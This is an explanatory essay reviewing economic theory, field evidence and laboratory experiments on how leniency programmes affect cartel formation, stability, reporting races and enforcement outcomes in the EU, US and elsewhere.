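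Now suppose the rate is one step below that level. Both firms know that if it rises one more step, they will both go to the authorities, where only one can be first. Each would therefore rather report now, while the other is still waiting. Both can foresee this too, so the same reasoning applies at each lower step. If the firms care enough about the future, and reporting alone carries a sufficiently lower penalty than reporting at the same time as the other firm, the reasoning continues all the way down, and the firms report immediately even though the authorities are nowhere near catching them. When Gärtner lets the detection rate move continuously instead of in steps, the firms no longer have to care about the future to a particular degree. Any advantage from being first is then enough, provided that there is some chance of the rate reaching the level at which everyone would report.

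Some cartels plainly do survive leniency programmes, although this result, taken literally, implies that none could. Gärtner points out that in 78 European cases between 1996 and 2008, firms often applied well after their cartel had collapsed, so they can't all have been racing from the start. The model allows for such delays if news comes in large, infrequent pieces. It also seems unlikely that many managers would reason through dozens of steps about what their rivals expect.

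The more believable lesson is that the gap in treatment between the first and second firms to report can matter more than the size of the discount. A programme that gives the first reporter a small fine can still start a race to report if it treats latecomers much more harshly. The race is stronger if the authorities distinguish between applicants who arrive only hours apart, as the American marker system does. If they treated everyone who applied in the same week equally, a firm could safely wait a few days to see what the others did.

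### One winner, or a queue

These models mostly favour giving leniency to only one applicant. In the two-conspirator example, a conspirator who stays silent but can still halve the penalty by confessing later loses much less if betrayed, so silence remains the better choice until the chance of betrayal exceeds 44%, rather than 29%. In Chen and Rey's model, if both firms in the cartel could get leniency, they could collude, report together and pay very little, so the best policy would be to offer no leniency at all.

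Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, reach a different answer for one-off crimes in which a single report may not be enough to convict everyone. Under ordered leniency, each offender's discount depends on the order in which they report. In one example, two offenders face a 20% chance of detection. Without leniency, neither reports, and each has an expected fine of 20% of the maximum.

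Suppose that after one offender reports, the authorities have only a 40% chance of convicting the other. If the second reporter got no discount, an offender who expected the other to report would do better to stay silent and risk conviction. Landeo and Spier propose charging the first reporter 20% of the fine and the second 60%. Both then report immediately, because neither knows who will be first, and each can expect to pay 40% of the fine. This doubles the expected penalty without adding investigators.

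If one report gives the authorities a 75% chance of convicting the other offender, the second reporter needs no discount. The authorities can charge the first reporter 20% of the fine and the second all of it, and both offenders will still report, with an expected penalty of 60% of the fine. In Landeo and Spier's model, the second reporter should get a discount only if the chance of conviction is below the midpoint between the detection rate and 100%, which is 60% here.

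They also find that the authorities can be less generous if the offenders already distrust each other. In the 75% case, the first reporter could pay 30% of the fine instead of 20%, and the expected penalty would rise to 65%. Raising the share to 30% is risky, because two offenders who trust each other would then both stay silent.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has used something like this scale. In 2014 it charged Christopher Saridakis, an executive at GSI Commerce, and several others over tips they had passed on or used before eBay bought the company. One defendant who cooperated early paid no penalty, another who helped the prosecution paid half of his profits, and a third defendant paid at least three times his profits. Saridakis went to prison.

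The best offer therefore depends on how much each conspirator knows. In a price-fixing ring, where every member attends the meetings and keeps the emails, one report may be enough, and rewarding only the first person to report brings reports soonest. In a plot where the organisers tell people only what they need to know, the first report may prove little, so the authorities have more reason to offer something to the next person. Landeo and Spier extend their model to larger groups and find that ordered leniency discourages large conspiracies more than small ones. Some criminals might respond by working in smaller groups, which are also less likely to leak.

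### Late applicants and repeat offenders

Chen and Rey find that a programme should accept applicants once an investigation is under way if investigations seldom succeed without an insider's evidence, although for less stable cartels investigations must also be frequent. Harrington's 2008 model also supports accepting them, because an investigation can start a race to report. The firms rush to report when conviction looks likely, but may all stay quiet when it looks unlikely. If the authorities can already prove the case, however, leniency in this model only lowers the cartel's fines, so the applicant should have to provide something that makes a real difference.

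Greece is among the places that have excluded repeat offenders from leniency. In Chen and Rey's basic model, this exclusion makes the whole programme useless. Two firms can form a cartel, report it once and then form another. Neither can get leniency again, so neither has to worry that the other will report, and the second cartel is as stable as if the programme didn't exist. If the authorities watch the industry closely after the first case, the exclusion still weakens the programme but doesn't make it useless.

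### Should ringleaders qualify?

The case for excluding ringleaders from leniency is partly about fairness, since it seems wrong for the person most to blame to go free while recruits are punished. It is also about incentives, because a ringleader who can count on immunity risks less by starting a conspiracy. If there is a reward, someone could even organise a plot to betray it.

But ringleaders usually know the most. In 1992, Bruce Kobayashi argued that a prosecutor who is plea bargaining and wants to convict as many people as possible should give the best deal to the most guilty defendant, if that defendant also has the best evidence against the others. Spagnolo thinks this logic probably extends to leniency, but suggests that a cartel that expected its leader to receive the best offer could give the leader a larger share of the profits, so that the leader would also lose the most by reporting.

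Excluding a ringleader from immunity also reduces the other conspirators' fear of betrayal. Suppose one of the two conspirators in the example is the ringleader. The ringleader would face the full penalty even after reporting, so has no reason to report. The other conspirator knows this, puts the chance of betrayal at zero, and prefers the 6 from silence to the 2 from reporting. The offer of immunity then has no effect unless the authorities add a reward. In a group of ten, the exclusion would do less damage because the nine other members could still race each other to report. A narrow exclusion like the American one therefore weakens the offer only slightly in a large cartel, but could weaken it a lot in a very small plot.

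### Planning to report

Leniency lowers the penalty for whoever reports, and conspirators may plan to take advantage of this. Members of several cartels could take turns reporting whenever one of them seemed likely to be caught. Chen and Rey study a simpler version, in which two firms collude and then both report, every year. With full immunity for whoever is first, each firm pays half the fine on average. If the fine is 20, that is 10 a year, which is more than firms would pay if they could expect to pay only 4 by staying quiet. This strategy saves money only if the detection rate is above 50% or the authorities pay a large reward.

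Economists disagree about rewards. In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Spagnolo proposes giving the first reporter all the fines that the other members pay. He shows that high enough fines could then deter every cartel without any inspections, because each firm would know that its partners had an overwhelming reason to betray it. As long as the reward is no larger than the others' fines, a group can't make money from the state by taking turns to collect it. Chen and Rey reply that such a group could still get its fines back. In a two-firm cartel, the reward would equal the other firm's fine, so if the firms took turns reporting, the payments would cancel out over time and collusion would cost them nothing.

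The disagreement depends largely on whether conspirators who have agreed to report together can trust each other to do so. Chen and Rey assume that neither can report before the other. If one could, a large reward would tempt it to do so, and the agreement to report together would fail. They recommend a compromise in which the reward increases as the detection rate falls. With the numbers used earlier (a detection rate of 20%, a fine of 20 and a *δ* of 0.8), the best policy is full immunity plus a reward of about 6.7, a third of the fine.

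Chen and Rey accept that cartels rarely seem to report repeatedly in practice. Where managers can go to prison, few would volunteer to report second. Taking turns to report also requires a crime that the same people can repeat, so this objection to rewards is weak for a plot that ends for good once somebody reports it. False accusations are a more general danger. Spagnolo's survey cites models in which high rewards tempt people to invent evidence and courts respond by demanding stronger proof. Some economists therefore want tougher penalties for fabrication alongside large rewards.

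A reward can go to an employee instead of a company. Cécile Aubert, William Kovacic and Patrick Rey point out that a colluding firm would then have to pay everyone who knows about the cartel to stay silent. Each person who knows raises the cost of the conspiracy, so the firm would try to tell fewer people and might avoid replacing staff who already know.

### Evidence as a hostage

The threat to report can also help sustain a crime. In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) analyse one-off illegal deals in which one side has to act first. Suppose an entrepreneur pays an official a bribe for a permit. The official could keep the money without issuing the permit. The entrepreneur can't sue, and threatening to go to the police is pointless if reporting brings a certain penalty of 20 instead of a 20% risk of it. A sensible entrepreneur therefore doesn't pay,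 and the crime doesn't take place.

Suppose the law cuts the penalty to 2 for anyone who reports. The entrepreneur's expected penalty from staying quiet is 4, so an entrepreneur who has been cheated does better by reporting. The official knows this and issues the permit. The entrepreneur then stays quiet to protect the profits from it. A policy meant to create distrust has therefore helped two strangers rely on each other. They may even record their agreement on purpose, to have evidence that can be used if one of them cheats.

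Buccirossi and Spagnolo identify two ways to avoid this. The authorities can ensure that a reporter never faces a lower penalty than they would expect from staying quiet, but that would also make leniency useless against long-running conspiracies. Or they can offer at least one side a reward larger than anything it could gain from the deal. That side could then no longer credibly promise to keep quiet, so creating the evidence would be too dangerous.

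Cartel members might use the same threat against anyone who cuts prices. Whether this strengthens the cartel depends on who can report first. Chen and Rey think the cheat usually can, because it chooses when to act and can report before the others notice. But some arrangements remove that advantage. Spagnolo gives the example of public contracts, where the authorities often have to rerun an auction if they learn that companies rigged the bids. A company that undercuts its partners and reports them at the same time then loses the contract it has just won, so it gains little from cheating.

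Simulations by Joe Chen and Joseph Harrington suggest that intermediate leniency can make cartels more stable, because members use it only to punish someone who has already cheated. Generous leniency prevented some cartels and lowered the prices that others charged.

### Fewer resources for other cases

In most of these models, a leniency programme leaves the rest of enforcement unchanged. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, drop that assumption. In their model, cartels form, collapse and form again across many industries, and the authority has limited staff. Each additional case reduces the authority's chance of winning those in which it has no inside witness.

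Leniency applications in the model come from cartels that are already collapsing. Prosecuting these cartels doesn't stop any active collusion, but it takes up lawyers who could have been shutting down cartels that still work. Something similar may happen in practice. A researcher told Harrington and Chang that the firm had applied before the cartel ended in only 13 of 110 European cases with a successful leniency applicant.

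The prospect of a race for leniency when a cartel ends still deters some cartels from forming. But if fines are low, it deters few, and the loss of other enforcement can outweigh the benefit. The country then has more cartels than before, even though many companies apply for leniency. Harrington and Chang prove that this can happen even if the authority chooses its other cases as well as possible, provided that it prosecutes every leniency case and leniency doesn't save it enough work on those cases. They think these conditions are realistic in some places. In Chile, for instance, the maximum fine was about $25 million per company when prosecutors were pursuing a suspected chicken cartel in a market worth about $1 billion a year.

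The remedy is to handle leniency cases quickly, so that staff have time to find other cartels. If an authority was catching hardly anyone before it introduced leniency, there is little enforcement for leniency cases to crowd out, and in the model a programme that offers full immunity then can't increase the number of cartels. Crowding out should also matter much less for rare and very serious crimes, since a government that receives a credible report of a coup plot, for example, is unlikely to run short of prosecutors as a result.

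In Harrington and Chang's simulations, leniency shortened the lives of fragile cartels the most, while in some runs the most stable cartels lasted longer than they did without it. Members of stable cartels seldom race to report, so they have little to fear from the programme, and they benefit if investigators are busy with another cartel's confession.

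## What happened to real cartels after leniency was introduced

Leniency programmes now exist in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in an OECD database. Economists can therefore compare cartels before and after many of these programmes began, but only the cartels that authorities caught. If a programme exposes badly run cartels and misses the rest, cartels in general will look badly run.

The samples are small too. Hinloopen and colleagues note that a jurisdiction catches few cartels each year, so researchers often reuse largely the same cases. The European Commission also has no fixed template for publishing case details, so an apparent change in cartels may only be a change in what officials wrote down.

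### The number of cartels caught

The timing of discoveries can help distinguish better detection from a growing number of cartels. Suppose ten cartels form each year and the authorities catch a tenth of live cartels annually. If cartels end in no other way, the number of live cartels will settle at 100, and the authorities will catch ten a year. The table shows how different changes affect these numbers.

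| Change | Caught in year 1 | Caught in year 3 | Caught per year in the long run | Live cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The authorities catch 20% a year instead of 10% | 20 | 16 | 10 | 50 |
| They catch 20%, and only six cartels form each year | 20 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| They still catch 10%, but 20 cartels form each year | 10 | 12 | 20 | 200 |

Better detection produces a sudden jump in the number of cartels caught, then a decline. If that number falls below where it started, fewer cartels are forming. A growing number of cartels would instead produce a slow rise in the number caught.

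Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examines the 207 cartels that US authorities discovered between 1985 and 2005, controlling for economic growth, fines and the Justice Department's budget. Discoveries peaked after the 1993 reform and then fell. The results are consistent with leniency having improved both detection and deterrence.

This is some of the best evidence that leniency deters cartels, but it comes from one reform in one country, so other changes at about the same time could have contributed. Economic conditions matter, for example. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Miller suggested that comparing countries that introduced leniency at different times would give firmer answers.

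### How long the cartels lasted

*Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) proposed a different clue, how old cartels were when the authorities caught them. In its model, a cartel survives a year if no member finds it worthwhile to cheat and the authorities don't catch it. Suppose fragile cartels have an 80% chance of avoiding collapse each year, sturdy ones have a 95% chance, and the authorities catch 10% of each kind. A fragile cartel then has a 72% chance of surviving each year. A cartel's average lifetime is 1 divided by its yearly chance of ending, so fragile cartels last 3.6 years on average and sturdy ones last 6.9. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall average is a little over five years.

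If the authorities become better at catching cartels, the fragile ones are no longer worth the risk and break up at once. Only sturdy cartels are left to catch, so the average duration of detected cartels rises to 6.9 years. It falls later because the sturdy cartels also start to end sooner. If the authorities catch 15% of them a year and their chance of avoiding collapse drops to 90%, the average eventually falls to 4.3 years. An effective policy should therefore make the cartels in court records look longer-lived at first.

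Harrington and Chang simulated leniency separately because it reduces penalties as well as making detection more likely. In every version they tried, leniency reduced the number of cartels, and detected cartels lasted longer at first. In the long run their duration could rise or fall, so the early rise is the more informative sign. That rise depends on fragile cartels also being short-lived, which is plausible but not certain. The simulations also assumed that the authorities' other work continued unchanged. Harrington and Chang dropped this assumption in their later model of overstretched prosecutors.

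Brenner (2009) looked for these changes in 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, neither the number of detected cartels nor their duration increased. Hinloopen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first European programme deterred little, possibly because companies had to confess before they knew how much leniency they would get. Brenner's data end too early to test the more generous programme of 2002. Hoang and co-authors studied Commission decisions from 2000 to 2011 and found that more companies reported themselves after that reform.

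*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It covers all 243 cartel cases decided by the European Commission from 1969 to 2018 and by the Spanish authority from 1995 to 2018. Spain introduced leniency in 2008, 12 years after the Commission did, so the researchers could compare cartels in one jurisdiction with those in the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove trends that affected both. The researchers also grouped cartels by whether they had formed, and ended, before or after leniency became available.

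| Cartel | Estimated average duration | Estimated share still running after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Formed and ended before leniency | 7.0 years | 70% |
| Formed before leniency, ended after it began | 13.8 years | 95% |
| Formed and ended under leniency | 3.0 years | 20% |

In the second and third rows, the four-year figures cover only cartels that a leniency application exposed. Borrell and colleagues conclude that leniency first uncovered long-lived cartels and then led to fewer new ones.

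The way the researchers divided the cartels could produce part of this pattern even if leniency did nothing. A ten-year cartel is ten times as likely as a one-year cartel to be running on the date a leniency programme begins, so the middle group will contain unusually long-lived cartels. The last group leans towards cartels that ended quickly, because a cartel that formed in 2000 and was still hidden in 2018 isn't in the data. In the raw EU figures, cartels in leniency cases lasted 7.8 years on average and the others lasted 7.7. The contrast appears only after the researchers separate the leniency cases by when the cartel formed.

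Borrell and colleagues tried to correct part of this by dropping cartels from the middle group that had lasted longer than any cartel in the last group could have (22 years in the EU and 10 in Spain), and the results held. But dropping them doesn't correct for the greater chance that a long-lived cartel will be running when leniency is introduced. A fairer test would compare cartels the authorities discovered shortly before the programme began with those they discovered shortly afterwards. Brenner's comparison, which was closer to this, found no increase, although 61 cartels may be too few to show one.

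Studies of other samples mostly find the same rise and fall. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, found it in European and American cases. Choi and Hahn found it among 619 Korean cartels, though Feinberg and co-authors, also studying Korea, found only a small and mixed long-run effect. Borrell, García and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper, *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (2022), that Zhou grouped the cartels the same way they did. The two studies may therefore share the same bias, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

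### Prices, mergers and shareholdings

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by studying profit margins, since companies publish accounts whether or not anyone has caught them colluding. If leniency breaks up or deters many cartels, margins should fall across whole industries. Klein (2010) compared industries in OECD countries and found that leniency programmes made competition more intense. Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019) compared companies in countries that passed leniency laws at different times and found that profit margins fell after a law passed.

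These results are important because they don't depend on who got caught. But they can't fully isolate the effect of leniency, because a government that introduces it may also raise fines or hire more investigators, and those changes could have contributed to the fall in margins.

Dong, Massa and Zaldokas also found that mergers increased after the laws passed. Two companies that merge can set their prices together without a secret agreement that someone could report. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, Heim and co-authors (2022) found that purchases of minority shareholdings, which are stakes too small to give control, increased between domestic companies in countries that adopted an effective leniency programme. A company that owns 20% of a rival bears a fifth of any profit that rival loses, so it has less to gain by undercutting it. The shareholding may therefore help to hold a cartel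 together, or replace one.

Companies would have little reason to pay for mergers as substitutes for ordinary cartels if leniency had not made those cartels riskier. In that sense, the mergers are further evidence that the programmes worked. They also mean that customers may have gained less than you would expect from the number of cartels broken up.

### What prosecutors gained

Scott Hammond, an Antitrust Division official, said in 2000 that leniency had cracked more international cartels over the previous five years than all of the Division's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. European prosecutors also came to rely heavily on it. In data collected by Borrell and colleagues, 75 of the 104 EU cases that fell under the leniency programme began with an application. The Commission started 21% of these cases on its own initiative and 7% began with a complaint,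 compared with 72% and 23% of the cases without leniency.

Those shares don't prove that leniency crowded out other investigations, since they would also have fallen if leniency had simply added new cases. But an authority that gets most of its cases from confessions has less practice at finding cartels that don't confess. Competition Policy International's *CPI Antitrust Chronicle* (January 2019) asked whether regulators would go on depending "almost exclusively" on leniency.

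Fines rose as well. Adjusting for each cartel's duration, Borrell and colleagues estimate that fines before leniency discounts roughly doubled for cartels that formed before leniency and ended under it, and rose by 129% to 200% for cartels that formed later. When they instead matched each cartel with the most similar ones in the comparison group, fines came out many times higher, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Fines may have risen because insiders' evidence allowed the authorities to prove more. Some of the increase could also be due to tougher penalties under the Commission's new fining guidelines, issued in 1998 and revised in 2006.

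Studies disagree on whether leniency saves investigators time. Brenner found that investigations became about 1.5 years shorter. Borrell and colleagues found that they became one to two years longer, perhaps because officials had more evidence to read. They call this evidence weak because their method requires investigation times in Spain and the EU to have moved in parallel before leniency, and those times did not. A third study, by Vanhaverbeke and Buts, also failed to confirm Brenner's result. The length of investigations matters because, in Harrington and Chang's later model, slow leniency cases can leave a country with more cartels than before.

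Zhou and Gärtner's *Delays in Leniency Application* found that European companies often applied long after their cartel had collapsed, so many of these cases did not stop any active collusion. In such cases leniency only helps prosecutors punish a cartel that has already ended. The evidence that leniency breaks up active cartels is weaker. There are well-documented cases, and the duration studies support the same conclusion, but their main result could be distorted by how they group cartels. Miller's time pattern and the fall in profit margins are more persuasive evidence of deterrence than the duration studies, because neither depends on sorting cartels by when they formed. They make it likely that leniency prevented some cartels, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

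### Which companies report

Jiménez and co-authors (2023) studied which companies applied for leniency in the 132 cartels that the Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. According to a summary by Hinloopen and colleagues, cartels were more likely to report themselves when they expected higher fines, as the theory predicts, and when their members were more varied. But for ringleaders, a higher expected fine made reporting less likely.

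Heavier penalties seem to make a cartel's followers come forward more readily than its leaders, who usually know the most. The reason isn't obvious. A ringleader might fear that the Commission will decide it coerced the others, which would disqualify it from immunity and leave it facing the largest fine. It might also have the most control over the other members, and so be the least afraid that they will report first.

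Marvão (2016) studied the fine reductions that leniency applicants received in all the Commission's cartel cases from 1996 to 2014. The first company to report generally got a generous reduction. Repeat offenders also got larger reductions than other companies. They may have learned to exploit the system, for instance by keeping good evidence in case they needed it. Or they may have known from an earlier investigation what the Commission wanted and provided it faster.

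These explanations call for different responses. FREE Policy Brief's *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* adds that some industries may be prone to collusion whichever companies are in them, in which case punishing repeat offenders more harshly won't solve the problem. Marvão and Spagnolo (2023) also found that, in American sentencing, people involved in more than one cartel were less likely to go to prison than people involved in only one.

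### Why applications fell

Leniency applications fell sharply in the late 2010s, even as more countries introduced programmes. The table uses the yearly changes the OECD reports for jurisdictions that supplied figures throughout the decade, a group that does not include the United States. The last column is approximate because it is calculated by compounding the rounded yearly changes.

| Year | Change in applications | Level, if 2015 is 100 |
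|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Leniency applications reached 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The recovery was substantial but incomplete, and it partly reversed in 2024.

The pandemic explains much of the collapse in leniency applications in 2020. Officials could not visit offices, and the number of surprise inspections fell by 64%. A company that doesn't expect an inspection has less reason to confess. Inspections more than doubled in 2021, and applications began to recover. But applications don't always follow inspections. In 2023 they rose by 58% although inspections fell by 13%. The pandemic also can't explain why applications had already fallen by about a third between 2015 and 2019.

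Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for that earlier fall, at least in Europe. In 2014 the EU adopted a directive that made it easier for victims of cartels to claim compensation. Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 20, and would also have to pay damages of *D* to its customers if the cartel came to light. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay 20% of 20 + *D*. If it reports and receives immunity, it avoids the fine but will almost certainly have to pay *D*. Reporting is cheaper only if *D* is less than 5, a quarter of the fine. Without lawsuits, reporting would cost nothing and silence would cost 4 on average. (This ignores the profits from continuing the cartel, and the risk that another member will report.)

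If the chance that the authorities catch the company anyway rises to 50%, reporting is cheaper as long as the damages are less than the full fine of 20. Lawsuits should therefore discourage applications most where the authorities find few cartels on their own.

The EU directive gives applicants some protection. It limits what a company with immunity owes, and the Commission stressed in its 2022 guidance that courts may not order the disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases. Borrell and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In a theoretical paper, Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo conclude that lawsuits could even strengthen leniency if the law kept the first reporter's own liability as low as possible and gave victims the evidence to sue the other cartel members. The OECD lists the growth of private lawsuits as a possible cause of the decline, but its figures can't show how many companies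 stayed silent for that reason.

Marvão and Spagnolo (2023) blame what they call leniency inflation. If too many members of the same cartel get a reduction, each loses little by applying second or third and has little reason to hurry. They point to a gradual fall in the number of cartels convicted in the EU. The mechanism is sound in theory and fits the Commission's published discounts for latecomers well. It fits the timing less well, because the Commission has offered reductions to several members of the same cartel since 1996, and applications rose before they fell. Companies may have needed years to learn how large a reduction they could still get after waiting. Leniency inflation also does not easily explain the recovery from 2021 to 2023, unless the programmes became less generous.

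The most optimistic explanation is that leniency succeeded, and fewer cartels remain to report. Some of the largest cartel fines ever came between 2016 and 2018, including those for fixing truck prices in Europe and manipulating currency markets in the United States. These fines may have deterred other companies. Applications may also naturally surge as old cartels come to light and then settle at a lower level, as they do in the example at the start of this section.

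Better concealment would produce the same fall in applications. The OECD notes that the threat of prison can lead cartel members to set up stricter safeguards against detection and betrayal. If companies have moved from cartels to mergers and minority shareholdings, applications would also fall, but prices might not. Cartel investigations fell by about a third over the decade, but that could mean either that there were fewer cartels or that investigators had become worse at finding them.

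Harrington and Chang's duration test could help tell these two explanations apart. If cartels have become harder to detect, fragile ones should start forming again, and newly discovered cartels should at first be younger than before. If the risk of detection has risen and is deterring companies, newly discovered cartels should at first be older. To avoid the bias in the earlier studies, a researcher would need to compare cartels by date of discovery. The small number of cases would make any answer uncertain.

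No single explanation fits every year. Lawsuits probably account for some of the decline before 2020, and the pandemic for most of the drop that year. The rebound counts against the ideas that leniency had stopped working for good and that hardly any cartels were left. Companies' fear of detection is central to most of these explanations. The United States reported in *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), a note for an OECD discussion, that the Antitrust Division was using more aggressive investigative techniques to raise the risk of detection and so give cartel members more reason to defect.

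## What laboratory experiments found

Laboratory experiments let economists count every cartel that forms, including those that escape detection, which nobody can do in real markets. In the standard experiment, students play companies and earn more money if their company makes more profit. In each round they decide whether to discuss prices, and then each sets a price without seeing the others'. Discussing prices counts as forming a cartel. A computer plays the authority, detecting some cartels at random and fining their members. In some groups, members can also report their cartel in return for leniency.

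Researchers randomly assign players to different rules. If cartels are rarer in the groups with leniency, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, they can conclude that leniency caused it. They can seldom be as sure from field studies. They can also test offers that no government has made. But the experiments are less realistic than field studies, since players earned about €14 to €32 on average for an hour or two of their time.

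### Players who could only exchange prices

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had students in Amsterdam play in groups of three for at least 20 rounds. The company with the lowest price won the whole market. Players who agreed to talk had one minute and could exchange only acceptable price ranges. The chance of detection was 15% a round, and the fine was 10% of that round's revenue, slightly more than a member's profit from a round of successful collusion. Under leniency, the first member to report paid nothing, the second paid half the fine and the third paid all of it.

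Groups formed cartels in 27% of rounds without leniency and 13% with it. Under leniency, a member undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, compared with 75% without it, and members reported 78% of cartels. No cartel formed under leniency lasted more than one round.

Individual players, however, voted for a cartel about equally often with and without leniency. A cartel needed all three votes, and under leniency it was more common for two players to vote yes and the third to refuse. About 10% of the players never agreed to talk. Much of the deterrence therefore came from the rule that one player could block the cartel. In a real conspiracy, the other two might go ahead without that person.

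Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, used pairs instead, with 390 students in Stockholm and Rome. Each player could earn 100 points a round by competing or 180 by colluding at the best price. A player who undercut a loyal partner could earn 296, leaving the partner with 20. The detection rate was 10% and the fine was 200 points. Players could report in secret before their partner saw that they had cut their price, or wait until both prices were public. Under leniency, a player could therefore undercut a partner and claim immunity at the same time, whereas Hinloopen and Soetevent's players could report only after seeing the market price.

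Cartels existed in 96% of rounds with no penalty, 58% with fines alone and 26% with leniency. Under leniency, about 70% of the players who undercut a partner also secretly reported the cartel. With fines alone, almost none did, because they would have had to pay the fine.

Some pairs played under a fourth rule, which gave a player who reported alone the partner's fine of 200 points as a reward. In a given round, members reported 94% of cartels under this rule, compared with 51% under leniency. Average prices fell to the competitive level. Players proposed cartels more often than under leniency, mainly because they hoped to betray the partner and collect the reward, so an invitation to collude was likely to be a trap. In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, however, rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did. Players in that experiment could chat freely but set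 prices only once.

### Sturdier survivors

In the first experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, leniency prevented most cartels, but those that remained were more stable and charged higher prices than cartels in the groups with no penalties. As a result, average prices under leniency were no lower than with no cartel law.

Bigoni and colleagues think players stayed loyal because they could foresee how badly a betrayal would end. When the authority caught a cartel under fines alone, nearly 40% of pairs formed a new one immediately. After a member had cheated and reported under leniency, pairs almost never did. Or perhaps only the most trusting pairs formed cartels under leniency. Either way, an offer of immunity may remove the weaker conspiracies and leave those that are hardest to break. This effect isn't certain, because the surviving cartels in Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment were very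 fragile.

### Deterrence without detection

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2011), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues tested whether distrust alone can make leniency work, using 256 students in Rome, again in pairs. They compared a 1,000-point fine and a detection rate of either zero or 2% with the earlier 200-point fine and 10% detection rate.

They measure distrust by how confident a player must be in the partner's loyalty before loyalty becomes the better choice. Suppose the two players agree on the best joint price, a cheat undercuts it by two steps, and the cartel never re-forms after a betrayal. Each pair has an 85% chance of staying together for another round.

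- If the partner is loyal, loyalty is worth 1,200 points over the pair's expected time together and cheating is worth about 863, so loyalty gains 337.
- If the partner cheats, a loyal player earns 20 points that round and a fellow cheat earns 171, so loyalty loses 151.

Loyalty is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner is loyal is above 151/(151 + 337), or about 31%. Fines alone don't change this threshold, because cheats and loyal members face the same risk of a fine. With a fine of 1,000, leniency raises the threshold to about 66%, even if the detection rate is zero. A loyal player whose partner reports loses 1,000 points, whereas two players who both report lose 500 each, so the loss from misplaced loyalty rises by 500, to 651.

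The table compares these thresholds with how often players without a cartel tried to form one. The percentages in the last two columns are approximate, because most come from adding up the differences that Bigoni and colleagues report. With no penalties, players without a cartel tried to form one a little under 80% of the time.

| Detection rate and fine | Confidence needed under leniency | Tried to form a cartel, fines alone | Tried to form a cartel, leniency |
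|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, fine of 200 | 50% | 59% | 34% |
| 0%, fine of 1,000 | 66% | 54% | 28% |
| 2%, fine of 1,000 | 75% | 38% | 25% |

Under leniency, the more confidence a cartel required, the fewer players tried to form one. Raising the detection rate from zero to 2% reduced attempts by 16 percentage points with fines alone but by only 3 points with leniency, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Completed cartels under leniency did fall significantly, from 9% to 4%. These players seem to have worried more about each other than about the authority. Their worry was justified, because in all 20 cases where a player undercut a partner under leniency with a detection rate of zero, the player also reported the partner.

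Fear of betrayal doesn't explain the whole drop. With fines alone and no chance of detection, nobody had a financial reason to report, and in theory the fine should have deterred no one. Yet attempts were more than 20 points lower than with no penalties. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that some players held back because the instructions told them that price discussions were illegal. The further fall of 26 points when the researchers added leniency is better evidence for fear of betrayal.

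The experiment also supports the theory that a threat to report can hold a conspiracy together. When the fine was 200 and there was no leniency, some players reported partners who cheated, out of revenge, and paid the fine themselves. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, attempts to form a cartel fell from 59% to 32%. Players had apparently been more willing to join a cartel when they could punish cheating. At a fine of 1,000, revenge was too expensive to be a believable threat.

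Hinloopen and colleagues report that Chowdhury and Wandschneider also found leniency to be more effective when fines are high and the detection rate is low than when fines are low and the detection rate is high. A government that rarely discovers plots by itself could therefore still deter some of them by offering immunity, if the other plotters face a heavy penalty.

### What happens when the players can talk

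In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2021) let pairs of students in Groningen chat about anything they liked, since real conspirators exchange more than numbers. The overall detection rate was 15% a round. A successful cartel earned each member 5 points a round, and the fine was 9 points.

Cartels existed 39% of the time without leniency and 25% of the time with it. The difference could be real, but with 17 pairs in one condition and 35 in the other, it could also be due to chance. Leniency more clearly delayed cartels. Among pairs that formed a cartel, the first one began on average in about the fourth round without leniency and about the ninth with it. By the last five rounds, prices with leniency were as high as prices without it.

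The chats show how players managed this. Of the pairs that talked under leniency, 73% agreed not to report if the authority opened an investigation. One pair agreed in its first conversation that both players would charge the maximum price, never chat again, and report only to punish the other for cheating. In another pair, a player who had undercut their partner offered to make up for it by letting the partner do the same in the next round. Pairs were also more likely to discuss earlier rounds under leniency (43%) than without it (13%).

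People who can only exchange prices can't explain a low price, apologise for it or ask what the other person would do in an investigation, so each has to assume the worst. Dijkstra and colleagues' players could talk to each other, and under leniency someone broke a price agreement only about 8% of the time.

Cartel members also continued to trust each other after the authority exposed them. Under leniency, they charged an average price of 9 out of a possible 10 without talking again, compared with 3.4 in pairs that had never colluded. The experiment punished only conversation, so they could keep the profits without risking punishment.

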